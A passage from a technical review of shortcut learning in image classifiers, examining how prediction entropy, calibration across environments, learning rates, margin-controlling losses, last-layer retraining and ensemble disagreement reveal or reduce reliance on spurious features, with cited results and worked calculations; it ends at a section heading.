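An unusual background can also raise entropy while the core feature is still visible. *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) studied skin lesion classifiers trained on images from 18 sources. For every method tested, images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital had the highest mean entropy and the lowest accuracy. These images have a white background, whereas the other sources use black.

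The researchers took 16 of these images and replaced the white background with black. In a second version, they also painted out the marks surgeons had drawn on the skin. They then measured the prediction entropy of five methods for estimating uncertainty. MC Dropout and DropConnect average several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, Flipout averages predictions made with weights drawn at random from learned distributions, and Deep Ensembles averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. DUQ uses the distance between an image's features and the typical features of each class. Each method had one output for malignant or non-malignant and another for five types of diagnosis.

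| Method | Original, two classes | Black background | Marks also removed | Original, five classes | Black background | Marks also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles | 0.504 | −0.074 | −0.114 | 0.475 | +0.068 | +0.075 |
| MC Dropout | 0.224 | −0.066 | −0.097 | 0.234 | −0.045 | −0.099 |
| DropConnect | 0.283 | −0.219 | −0.158 | 0.286 | −0.188 | −0.154 |
| Flipout | 0.590 | −0.119 | −0.135 | 0.805 | −0.106 | −0.099 |
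| DUQ | 0.408 | −0.092 | −0.174 | 0.462 | −0.052 | −0.052 |

The "original" columns give the mean prediction entropy on the unedited images, and the other columns give the change from it. With two classes, the black background lowered entropy for all five methods. With five classes, it lowered entropy for four of them and raised it for Deep Ensembles. Removing the marks as well made the drop larger for four methods with two classes, but only for MC Dropout with five classes.

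Koole and colleagues did not report changes in accuracy because they considered them too noisy to interpret. With 16 images, a single prediction that becomes right or wrong moves accuracy by about 6.3 percentage points. The entropy changes come from the same images and are also uncertain. Koole and colleagues call them suggestive and note that the edit changes the lighting and contrast around the lesion as well as the background.

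The lesion remains visible in every version, so this is not a spurious-only test. Lower entropy after the edit doesn't mean that the networks rely on a black background to make a diagnosis. A simpler explanation is that the white background was unusual and made the predictions less certain, though this probably doesn't fully explain the high entropy of these images. With two classes, Deep Ensembles had a mean entropy of 0.160 on the full test set. The 16 images started 0.344 above that, and the black background removed only about a fifth of the difference. For DropConnect, it removed about nine tenths of the corresponding difference. If the white background is responsible, putting it behind lesions from other sources should also raise entropy.

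The researchers also noticed a possible shortcut that lowers entropy. Nearly all the non-malignant images with very low entropy contained a measurement marker that a clinician had placed next to the lesion. The researchers did not measure the marker's effect, but relying on it as a sign of a harmless lesion would be dangerous, because clinicians measure lesions that they think are worth examining.

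### When the confidence is correct

The controls so far help establish whether the patch caused the low entropy. Even if it did, the network's confidence may be justified. Suppose the patch colour matched the class in 95% of training images, the ten digits were equally common, and the exceptions were spread evenly. If someone covers the digit and leaves a blue patch visible, the best possible estimate is that the digit is a 3 with probability 0.95. Formally, a predictor that can't see the digit *d* should average over what it might be:

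$$p(y \mid s) = \sum_d p(y \mid d, s)\, p(d \mid s)$$

where *s* is the patch colour. With *y* = 3 and *s* = blue, the result is 0.95. The entropy of this ideal prediction is 0.31 nats, slightly lower than the 0.34 nats of the network with *b* = 5.

One can even calculate how much the patch should contribute to the logits. If the digit and the patch provide independent evidence about the class, Bayes' rule says to add

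$$\ln \frac{0.95}{0.05/9} \approx 5.14$$

to the logit of the shortcut class. A *b* of 5 is therefore close to the correct weight for this correlation. The same predictor would still follow a clearly written digit, because the evidence from the digit would be much stronger than 5.14.

Singla and colleagues accept a version of this argument for the matchstick and its flame, so they designed their training objective to become ordinary training when the core features are absent or their location is unknown. They also found a feature, probably mountains, that was spurious for alpine ibex, marmots and skis but core for valleys and volcanoes. A network that confidently labels a picture of an empty mountain "volcano" may be wrong, but it is using a core feature of that class.

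The argument is weaker for a blank canvas than for a covered digit. A covered digit still has a correct label, and the patch is good evidence about it, so a confidence of 0.95 is reasonable. If the image plainly contains no digit, the correct answer is "no digit", which a softmax over ten digits can't represent, so a confidence of 0.10 seems more sensible. Training doesn't determine whether the network should treat a missing digit as hidden or absent.

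Low entropy that remains after these controls shows that the network uses the patch. This is a fault only if the correlation between patch and digit will fail when the network is in use. If colours become random, a blue patch on a covered digit justifies a probability of only 0.10, and a network that still gives 0.95 is badly overconfident. The network's confidence remains correct if the same factory keeps printing the same patch on the same digit.

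### Testing whether the correlation is stable

Data from several sources can provide evidence for that premise. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) considers a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the combined data, but it is wrong by 5 percentage points in each hospital. Wald and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may use a feature whose relation to illness varies between hospitals.

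The same check works for patches. If blue indicates a 3 in 85% of cases from one source and 95% from another, a network that uses only the patch gives the same probability for both and can't be right about both. The condition that Wald and colleagues propose is calibration in every environment *e*, which for two classes coded 0 and 1 means

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = \alpha,\ E = e\,] = \alpha$$

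for every probability α that the classifier *f* gives in that environment. They prove that for linear classifiers and normally distributed features, a classifier that meets this condition gives zero weight to the spurious features. The proof requires more than twice as many environments as spurious features, and the environments must differ enough from one another. Calibration isn't sufficient for a good classifier, because one that always outputs the overall frequency of illness can also be calibrated, so accuracy has to be checked separately.

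Their experiments with neural networks support the same conclusion as the theorem, but less strongly. They trained 300 models with three methods on Colored MNIST, where colour is correlated with the digit in training and the correlation reverses in the test data. Average calibration error across the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, so better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate after the reversal. On satellite images from several regions, calibrating an ordinary network on the combined data raised its accuracy in the worst unseen region only from 32.6% to 33.1%. Limiting the worst error in any one region raised it to 37.2%, and fine-tuning the network for calibration in every region raised it to 44.2%. On tissue images from an unseen hospital, however, calibrating on the combined data and limiting the worst error both gave 71.2% accuracy. Wald and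 colleagues think their theory motivates the method but does not fully justify it, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

This check uses ordinary images, so it avoids the problems that edited inputs cause. But it can detect only differences between the available sources. If blue indicates a 3 in 95% of cases in every source, a network that relies on the patch can pass. Wald and colleagues would not call the patch spurious, because they define a spurious correlation as one that varies between environments. Whether the correlation will vary in the future depends on why the colours and digits go together, and finding that out requires knowing how the images were made.

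## Comparing training methods: procedure and findings

An entropy or agreement rate describes one trained network, but a claim that one training method leads to less shortcut reliance than another applies to all the networks the two methods might produce. Testing the claim therefore requires training several networks per method under conditions that differ only in the method.

Few published studies, if any, seem to report entropy or confidence on spurious-only inputs for two or more training methods, and a brief search found none. The nearest match on entropy is the skin lesion experiment by Koole and colleagues, but the lesion stayed in the image. Xiao and colleagues tested networks on backgrounds alone and found that accuracy dropped after training on random backgrounds, which amounts to a comparison of agreement rates. *Corner Cases* (2025) classifies images from which an inpainting model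 has removed the object, but it uses accuracy to find classes, such as snorkel and bobsled, that have strong spurious features. Most of the findings in this section come from accuracy on conflicting inputs or similar measures. They are indirect evidence about what the entropy test would show, and in some cases there is reason to expect that test to disagree with them.

### A procedure in six steps

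Suppose the question is whether a new training method makes the digit classifier rely less on the patches than ordinary training does.

1. Make all the test inputs before training any network, and don't change them afterwards. They include the spurious-only inputs, a matched neutral input for each, a correlated test set and a conflicting test set.
2. Give both methods the same training images, the same architecture and the same tuning budget, meaning the same number of trial runs for choosing settings such as the learning rate.
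3. Train several networks with each method, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training images.
4. For each network, record accuracy on the correlated and conflicting sets, and entropy, confidence and the agreement rate on the spurious-only inputs.
5. Subtract the same network's values on the neutral inputs.
6. Average over images so that each network contributes one value per measure. Then compare the two groups of networks, and base the interval for the difference on the variation between seeds.

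Choosing the inputs first prevents anyone from picking, even unintentionally, the edit that favours the new method. An edit that resembles the method's own training images also favours it. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained classifiers on objects pasted onto other backgrounds, after filling the holes left by the original objects. The fillers they tried were an inpainting network, scrambled patches, scrambled pixels, the average pixel value, a constant value and random noise. A fair test of such a classifier would use at least one filler that was not used in its training.

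Small differences in the training data can matter more than the training method. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) compares ordinary training with eight debiasing methods on coloured digits. When 0.5% of the training images lacked their digit's usual colour, ordinary training reached 34.6% accuracy on an unbiased test set, and the best debiasing method reached 66.7%. When 5% lacked it, ordinary training reached 81.6%.

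Tuning requires a rule for choosing the winning settings. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy for early stopping, so that no method benefited from information about the backgrounds at that stage. However, two learning rates can give the same accuracy on correlated validation data and still produce models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Validation images whose backgrounds conflict with their class would reveal the difference, but the comparison would then apply only to people who have such images.

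Subtracting the neutral values can reverse a ranking. Suppose an ordinary network has a mean entropy of 0.9 nats on lone patches and 1.0 on blank canvases, and a network trained with the new method has 1.4 and 2.2. The patch lowers entropy by 0.1 nats in the ordinary network and by 0.8 in the other, which suggests that the new method increased shortcut reliance, although the lone-patch values alone would suggest that it reduced it. Most of the ordinary network's low entropy probably comes from the canvas. A difference in entropies can also mislead when the canvas already favours one class, so it helps to report the change in logits as well.

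To measure the agreement rate, one can count how often the prediction on a neutral input matches the shortcut class of the missing patch. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar comparison for text classifiers with a one-sided two-proportion z-test. Their test treats each text as a separate observation, which suits a question about one classifier but would understate the uncertainty in a comparison of training methods.

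### How many networks to train

Comparing training methods using one network per method can be misleading, because results can vary widely between runs. In *BiasBed* (2022), ten ordinary training runs on ImageNet all reached between 73.5% and 74.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but between 18.1% and 28.7% on images reduced to edges. Four runs with a debiasing method scored between 21.3% and 38.7% on the edge images. Depending on which two networks a researcher compared, the debiasing method could have looked 20.6 points better than ordinary training or 7.4 points worse.

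Testing each network on more images doesn't solve this. Suppose five networks from one method each classify 1,000 lone patches. Their mean entropies vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, and predictions by the same network vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If one treats the 5,000 predictions as independent, the standard error of the mean is 0.007 nats. The correct value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2}{5} + \frac{0.3^2}{5000}} \approx 0.18 \text{ nats}$$

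which is about 25 times as large and depends almost entirely on the number of networks. The 95% interval is then about ±0.50 nats, and a million patches per network would hardly narrow it.

The number of seeds needed depends on the method. One of the eight debiasing methods for coloured digits had standard deviations of 12.6 and 13.7 points at two levels of conflict, where ordinary training had 0.7 and 1.3. The number may also depend on the features. *Beyond Distribution Shift* measured accuracy on inputs with only the core feature. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious feature was harder to learn than the core feature, and mostly fell to chance level (about 50%) when it was easier. One pair of features gave about 69%, with a larger spread between runs. The paper conjectures that networks vary more in which feature they use when both are about equally hard to learn. An intermediate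 average could therefore combine networks that mostly use the digit with networks that mostly use the patch, so it makes sense to plot each network separately.

Networks trained on the same dataset are also all affected by its chance features, such as two patch colours that happen to look alike. In the bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) addressed this by generating five versions of a dataset and running the training four times on each. Hidayat computed the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, resampling the datasets and then the training runs within each dataset 2,000 times. Training the thesis's 3,710 small networks took 17.1 hours on one laptop graphics processor, or about 17 seconds each, so training time is a poor reason to train only one network on digits with patches.

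### Learning rate and confident errors

The learning rate sets the size of each gradient descent step. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) compared learning rates on several datasets with a spurious feature. In most experiments, they kept the rate constant during training and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They usually averaged results over at least three seeds. The spurious feature was independent of the class in the test sets for the digit and object tasks.

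The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracies, in percent, across the learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues tried. In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is the digit's colour. Double MNIST shows two digits, and the brighter one on the right is spurious. MNIST-CIFAR combines a photograph of an object with a digit, and the digit is spurious. Conflicting images made up 2.5% of the training images in the first two datasets and 10% in MNIST-CIFAR.

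| Dataset | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | Fully connected | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training started to break down. The effect was small for the fully connected networks and very large for the ResNet-50s. It was also modest in a more realistic case, a vision transformer that predicted an attribute of faces in the CelebA dataset, where worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

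These ranges show why the tuning budget matters. A new method compared with ordinary training at one small learning rate could appear to gain 20 points that ordinary training would also have gained at a larger rate. Other settings can have a similar effect. For a ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, changing only the batch size moved accuracy between 68.4% and 90.3%, and changing only the momentum moved it between 68.4% and 91.2%. Barsbey and colleagues recommend large learning rates as a baseline for any proposed remedy.

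In their explanation, the network learns the easy spurious feature early in training and follows it even on conflicting examples. Large steps make the weights, and therefore the logits, grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in these errors. The cross-entropy loss then comes mostly from the conflicting examples. The table shows this calculation for two classes, with 2.5% conflicting examples and a network that always follows the spurious feature. The "lead" is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other class.

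| | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on an example that follows the shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Loss on a conflicting example | 2.13 | 4.02 |
| Conflicting examples' share of total loss | 30% | 85% |
| Conflicting examples' share of the gradient at the logits | 16% | 58% |

Doubling the logits hardly increases the gradient from an example that conflicts with the shortcut, but it removes most of the gradient from examples that follow it. Barsbey and colleagues prove that when the logits are multiplied by *k*, the ratio of the loss on conflicting examples to the loss on shortcut-following examples grows roughly as $k e^{\alpha k}$, where α is the logit margin on the shortcut-following examples. Scaling up the logits this way resembles adding conflicting examples to the training set.

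In their experiments, test accuracy was higher when the conflicting examples' share of the loss reached a higher peak during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the learning rate affects both quantities. The timing also fits, since they got almost all of the benefit of the large rate when they lowered it from 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 steps. However, networks don't always learn the spurious feature first. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that they can learn both features at the same time, and that debiasing methods which assume separate phases can then fail completely.

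Barsbey and colleagues also tested an alternative explanation suggested by Puli and colleagues and found the opposite of what it predicts. Under this explanation, large learning rates keep the network from reaching the solution with the largest margin, which leaves losses more even across examples. The ratio of average loss on examples that follow the shortcut to average loss on conflicting examples should then be closer to 1 at a large rate. It was lower at the large rate than at the small one, at 0.0034 against 0.0039 on Colored MNIST and 0.0000074 against 0.0095 on Double MNIST.

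None of this would help the digit classifier if every 3 had a blue patch, because the explanation requires at least a few conflicting examples in the training data.

The spurious-only test could also rank the learning rates in the wrong order. In an invented example, the digit adds 6 to the logit of its class and the patch adds 5 at a small learning rate, while at a large rate they add 24 and 8. The patch's weight relative to the digit falls from five sixths to a third, so the model is much less likely to misclassify inputs where the two conflict. But entropy on a patch shown alone falls from 0.34 to 0.03 nats, because both contributions have grown. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happens. The "attribution entropy" that Barsbey and colleagues report doesn't answer this question, since it measures how widely the influential pixels are spread over an image.

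### Controlling the margin

Puli and colleagues traced shortcut reliance to cross-entropy's preference for large margins, and proposed losses that control the margin. One form of margin control adds a penalty on the size of the network's score *f*. For two classes coded +1 and −1, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* writes it as

$$L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-yf}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f^2$$

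The penalty increases the loss when some examples have much larger margins than others. In Puli and colleagues' linear set-up, with a shortcut ten times as strong as the core feature, an example that follows the shortcut has a margin of $10w_s + w_c$, and a conflicting one has $-10w_s + w_c$. These margins are equal only if $w_s$ is zero, so, ignoring noise, a loss that made all margins equal would remove the shortcut completely.

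The argument fails without conflicting examples. Every training example then has the margin $10w_s + w_c$, and the penalty limits this sum without affecting how much each feature contributes to it. Gradient descent from zero weights changes $w_s$ ten times as fast as $w_c$ for any λ, so the shortcut still supplies 99% of the score. The table shows the solution for two penalties.

| λ | Score with both features | Share from the shortcut | Confidence, spurious-only | Entropy, spurious-only (nats) |
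|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 99% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With no penalty, the score keeps growing during training and the entropy approaches zero. With λ = 1, the entropy is close to the two-class maximum of 0.69 nats. The network's relative reliance on the shortcut is the same in both cases, so comparing only entropies would wrongly suggest that margin control had nearly eliminated the shortcut.

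Conflicting examples don't guarantee success either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses linear networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. In its model, examples that follow the shortcut form large clusters and conflicting examples form small ones. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles, squared-error training gives the direction of cluster *k* a weight of magnitude

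$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take four clusters with centres at distance 1 from the origin, two containing 45% of the data each and two containing 5% each. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which is nearly even. With a variance of 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the direction of a large cluster has 6.5 times as much weight. In this model, the imbalance comes from the scatter within clusters.

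The paper proves that, as λ grows, the penalised cross-entropy solution approaches the squared-error solution, apart from its overall scale. A short calculation makes this plausible. A strong penalty keeps *f* near zero, where $\ln(1 + e^{-yf})$ is approximately $\ln 2 - yf/2$. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

$$L \approx \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(f - \frac{y}{2\lambda}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

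Strong margin control amounts to training with squared error and a small target, so it can favour the large clusters, as squared-error training can. An experiment with a two-layer network and four clusters in a plane was consistent with this. At λ = 1, the boundary between the classes was about the same as with squared error, and adding the penalty to squared error did not move it.

Margin control can fail, but it doesn't necessarily fail in general. The proof covers linear networks and an extremely strong penalty, and in the experiment, adding the penalty to cross-entropy did move the boundary. Whether the move is an improvement depends partly on how squared error compares with cross-entropy.

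### Squared error, cross-entropy and ensemble size

Hidayat compared these two losses on images that each show an MNIST digit as a black silhouette on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each digit class has *N* photographs that no other class uses, so the background determines the label in training. A larger *N* makes this shortcut harder to learn because the network has more photographs to associate with each class.

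The conflicting test set reuses the training photographs but reassigns the sets to different digits. Hidayat measured accuracy on it and the background-follow rate,

$$\mathrm{BFR} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x) = y_{\mathrm{bg}}\}\big]$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $y_{\mathrm{bg}}$ is the class that had the photograph in training. This is an agreement rate for inputs in which the digit is still present.

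Networks followed the background on nearly every image when *N* was small and mostly used the digit when it was large. The differences between training choices were largest at intermediate values of *N*. The table gives results in percent at *N* = 8 for a single LeNet and for an ensemble of eight, whose probabilities Hidayat averaged. The cross-entropy accuracies are calculated from the differences that the thesis reports.

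| | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, squared error | 71.3 | 88.4 |
| Accuracy, cross-entropy | 38.2 | 37.3 |
| Background-follow rate, squared error | 26.9 | 16.3 |

The 33.1-point gap between single networks has a 95% interval from 25.0 to 40.3. The ensemble's 17.1-point gain with squared error is less certain, with an interval from 8.4 to 26.8. With cross-entropy, the largest gain from averaging at any *N* was 5.3 points. At *N* = 64, where most networks already used the digit, cross-entropy was 2.7 points more accurate than squared error.

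The ensemble's accuracy and background-follow rate add up to 104.7%, which is possible only if some test images kept a background from their own class, so that a correct prediction also counted as following the background. If the ten background sets were reassigned at random, one would stay with its own class on average, and a perfect digit classifier would have a background-follow rate of about 10%. The fall from 26.9% to 16.3% would then be more than half of the distance to 10%.

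It is unclear whether the individual networks relied less on the background. Hidayat computed the rate after averaging and points out that averaging may cancel their disagreements. Entropy has a similar problem, because averaging networks that confidently disagree produces an uncertain prediction. Wimmer and colleagues give an example in which every network is certain but the average has a normalised entropy of 0.96.

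At *N* = 8, two types of wide ResNet with about three and six times as many weights as LeNet did worse than LeNet on the conflicting set, scoring 13.0% and 26.6%. They may have had enough capacity to memorise which photograph belonged to which digit. But at *N* = 16, one of the larger ResNets beat an ensemble of two smaller ones with nearly the same total number of weights by 25.4 points, so capacity doesn't have a simple effect. Hidayat excluded wide ResNets with less than 90% accuracy on the correlated test set. This removed up to half of the smaller type's runs at the larger values of *N*, which could bias the comparison.

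The comparison of losses has a more serious weakness, because Hidayat used a learning rate of 1.0 for both squared error and cross-entropy without tuning it for each. A rate that works well for squared error may work badly for cross-entropy, and the results from Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the learning rate alone can change shortcut reliance a great deal. The thesis also uses only one synthetic benchmark, in which the shortcut has no exceptions during training, whereas real correlations usually have some. Hidayat did not test standard datasets such as Waterbirds. The background-follow rate also misses cases where the background leads the classifier to predict a third class.

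A spurious-only test would be easy to add, since the photographs already exist without the digits. The original photographs from the training sets would be spurious-only inputs, and photographs that no network had seen would be neutral inputs. Entropy would need some care, though. If squared error is applied directly to the logits, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, a network that fits the targets perfectly has a softmax confidence of only

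$$\frac{e}{e + 9} \approx 0.23$$

and an entropy of 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. It would have the same entropy on a lone photograph even if it relied on the background completely. Temperature scaling could remove part of this difference, with the precautions described earlier, and the agreement rate wouldn't be affected.

### Retraining the last layer

One can train the network as usual and then retrain only its last layer on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. The earlier layers keep their weights, so they still compute both the core and the spurious feature, but the new last layer can give more weight to the core feature and less to the spurious one.

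*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this on ImageNet-9. Before retraining, a network correctly classified 92% of objects against black backgrounds and 86% against random ones. It could evidently recognise most of the objects, but a random background sometimes changed its answer. Retraining the last layer on images with random backgrounds improved accuracy on both kinds of image. *Complexity Matters* supports the premise that spurious features persist, finding that networks keep them in their internal representations after learning the core feature well, especially when the spurious feature is simpler.

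Last-layer retraining depends heavily on having conflicting examples. In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. Roder and Schweighofer found that last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 90.7% when those images were available. Without them, it reached 15.1%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. If water and waterbirds always appear together in the retraining data as well, retraining does not favor the bird over the background as a cue.

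Retraining the last layer can also fail if the earlier layers have lost the core feature, because a new last layer can't restore information that no longer reaches it. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that deep layers contribute to shortcut learning mostly by losing core features, and they conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers should depend on the dataset and the architecture. The word "sufficient" in the earlier paper's title therefore seems too strong as a general claim.

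Retraining should change the result of the spurious-only test because the test measures the output. In the three-network example, successful retraining would lower *b*, the patch's contribution to the logit, and raise the entropy on a lone patch. A test for whether the earlier layers encode the patch would give the same result before and after retraining. However, the retraining images all contain digits, so the new weights may cancel the patch's effect beside a digit but not on a blank canvas, where the earlier layers can respond differently. Low entropy on lone patches together with high accuracy on faded conflicting digits would suggest that this had happened.

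### Training that raises entropy on incomplete inputs

Some training methods act directly on the quantity that the test measures. For each training image *x*, one makes a version $\tilde x$ without the core feature, for example by masking the digit or deleting the informative words from a text. The network learns to classify *x* and to give a uniform prediction for $\tilde x$. A loss for this is

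$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(u \,\|\, p(\tilde x)\big)$$

where *u* is again the uniform distribution and γ sets the strength of the second term.

If training succeeds, the network passes the spurious-only test because it was trained to. It may have stopped using the patch, or it may have learned to recognise images with a missing digit. A network could give a uniform prediction whenever the digit is missing and follow the patch whenever a digit is present. It would then have maximum entropy on lone patches but 0% accuracy on conflicting inputs. The effects of this kind of training can be quite specific. For example, Hein and colleagues' network gave uncertain predictions on noise but not on unfamiliar objects.

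Such a network should be tested on edits that were not in its training. If training masked the digits with black, the test could use scrambled pixels, a canvas of another colour, or digits with most of their strokes missing. A conflicting test set is also necessary, because an unseen edit may still look like a missing digit. Fading the digits in steps makes that set more sensitive, as it does with any other method.

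The exact training target also matters. A method by Chang and colleagues, included in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, lowers the probability of the true class on images whose object has been replaced by background. With two classes, lowering one probability raises the other. If training continues until the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05 on a water scene without a bird, it predicts "landbird" with a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20 nats. The low entropy would look like ordinary shortcut reliance, but the agreement rate would be 0%. These figures are calculated, and the method may not lower the probability that far in practice.

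The method improved accuracy on conflicting inputs. After training on Waterbirds without the 240 conflicting images, it had a worst-group accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, which pastes objects onto other backgrounds and keeps the usual loss, reached 92.2%. It does not train networks to make uniform predictions, which are the test's target, so such training cannot explain its high accuracy. Neither result shows what the networks would predict from a background alone.

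Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use entropy for a different purpose. They want to make a classifier learn the core feature when every training image contains the shortcut. Their system has four networks:

- An ordinary classifier learns the shortcut.
- An encoder extracts the rest of the image's content, without the features that this classifier uses.
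- A decoder combines the encoder's output with those features to make new images. It alters them until a final classifier's predictions are as close to uniform as possible, while extra loss terms preserve the other content.
- The final classifier trains on the original and altered images, always with their true labels.

If this works on the digits with patches, the altered images contain recognisable digits and patches of an uninformative colour. The final classifier has to learn the digits to classify these images, so its entropy on them should fall as it improves. The decoder raises entropy, but the classifier is not trained to be uncertain.

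The final classifier also still trains on the original images, and Duboudin and colleagues want it to learn the shortcut too, because that feature might be useful in a real dataset. It could therefore be just as confident as an ordinary network on a lone blue patch, even if it has become much better at reading digits. In one of their test sets, every CIFAR-10 photograph has a patch in the average of the training colours. Accuracy on these images measures how well the classifier recognises the object when the patch carries no information. Testing whether a patch can still override the object would require patches in the colours of the wrong classes.

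## Entropy and disagreement in ensembles

Researchers comparing training methods train several networks per method, one for each seed. Averaging the output probabilities of a method's networks turns them into an ensemble, which is often more accurate than a single network. The entropy of the averaged probabilities can be high either because every network is unsure or because the networks confidently predict different classes.

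### Splitting the entropy of an average

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe the usual method. All members have the same architecture and train on the same data, but start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. For *M* members with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, the ensemble's prediction is

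$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

They recommend five members by default. Giving each member its own random resample of the data made performance worse in their experiments, so they train every member on the full dataset. In the digit example, every member therefore learns from the same pairing of patches and digits.

The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + I(Y;J)$$

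Here *J* is an ensemble member picked at random and *Y* is a class drawn from that member's probabilities. The left side is the ensemble entropy, the average on the right is the mean member entropy, and the mutual information $I(Y;J)$ measures disagreement. This is the identity used earlier for patch colours, with networks in place of colours. Disagreement is zero only if all members output the same probabilities.

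*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár et al., 2011) uses this split to choose which examples a person should label next. It selects inputs where total entropy is high but each model is confident, because the models disagree most on these inputs. Many researchers now call the mean member entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning that the input doesn't determine the class. They call the disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning that it is unclear which model is right.

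Suppose three ensemble members classify an image into three classes, and each gives probability 1 to a different class. The average is 1/3 for every class, so the ensemble entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible value. Every member's entropy is 0, so all 1.10 nats come from disagreement. Three members that each gave 1/3 to every class would produce the same average and the same ensemble entropy, but with no disagreement. Ensemble entropy can therefore be high even when every member is completely confident.

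Disagreement also can't exceed ln *M*, where *M* is the number of ensemble members. Three members classifying ten digits can reach at most 1.10 nats, or 48% of ln 10, and five can reach at most 1.61 nats, or 70%. Normalised disagreement is therefore hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes.

### Colour shortcuts and an unseen digit

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether shortcuts make ensemble members disagree. They sorted MNIST digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added one of two shortcuts to the training images. One coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class. The other added a single pixel of that colour in the top left corner. The shortcut appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images, and the rest stayed black and white, so no colour appeared with the wrong class. For each version, they trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks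 and repeated the experiment three times.

They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured handwritten zeros, a digit absent from training. When 95% or 100% of the training images had been coloured, disagreement was close to its maximum on most of the zeros shown in the results, while the mean member entropy was close to 0. The members were predicting different classes, each with very high confidence. Without a shortcut, few zeros produced full disagreement.

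The coloured pixel had a weaker effect. At 50% correlation, the results resembled those without a shortcut, and the members clearly disagreed only at stronger correlations. At 100%, they began to agree again later in training. Results with the pixel varied widely between runs. At 95%, accuracy on uncoloured digits averaged 67%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points over three runs. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 points, so some ensembles probably relied on the pixel much more than others.

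These results come from the plots mentioned earlier, which cover only the least confident 20% of predictions. Confidence here probably means the confidence of the averaged prediction. If so, the selection favours disagreement, because confident members produce an uncertain average only when they disagree. The ensembles trained without a shortcut went through the same selection, so comparing them with the ensembles trained on one is still informative.

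This test differs from the spurious-only one because an uncoloured zero contains neither the shortcut nor a digit from any of the three classes. That makes it closer to a neutral input, though not entirely neutral, since a zero shares curves with digits such as 6 and 9.

The members may disagree because an uncoloured image has equal values in its red, green and blue channels, so a network that classifies by colour receives similar evidence for all three classes. Small differences from the random starting weights could then decide which class a network predicts. If this explanation is right, colouring the zeros red should make the members agree on the class that was red in training. Ensemble entropy would fall from nearly its maximum to nearly 0, even though the networks would rely on colour as much as before. Wimmer and colleagues did not report this experiment, which would be much closer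 to a spurious-only test.

They do not treat disagreement as proof of a shortcut, because ambiguous or contradictory training data can also lead members to learn different things. They expect such data to raise the mean member entropy as well, though, which leaves less room for disagreement. Agreement does not rule out a shortcut either, since all the members may have learned the same one.

### When the members agree on the wrong class

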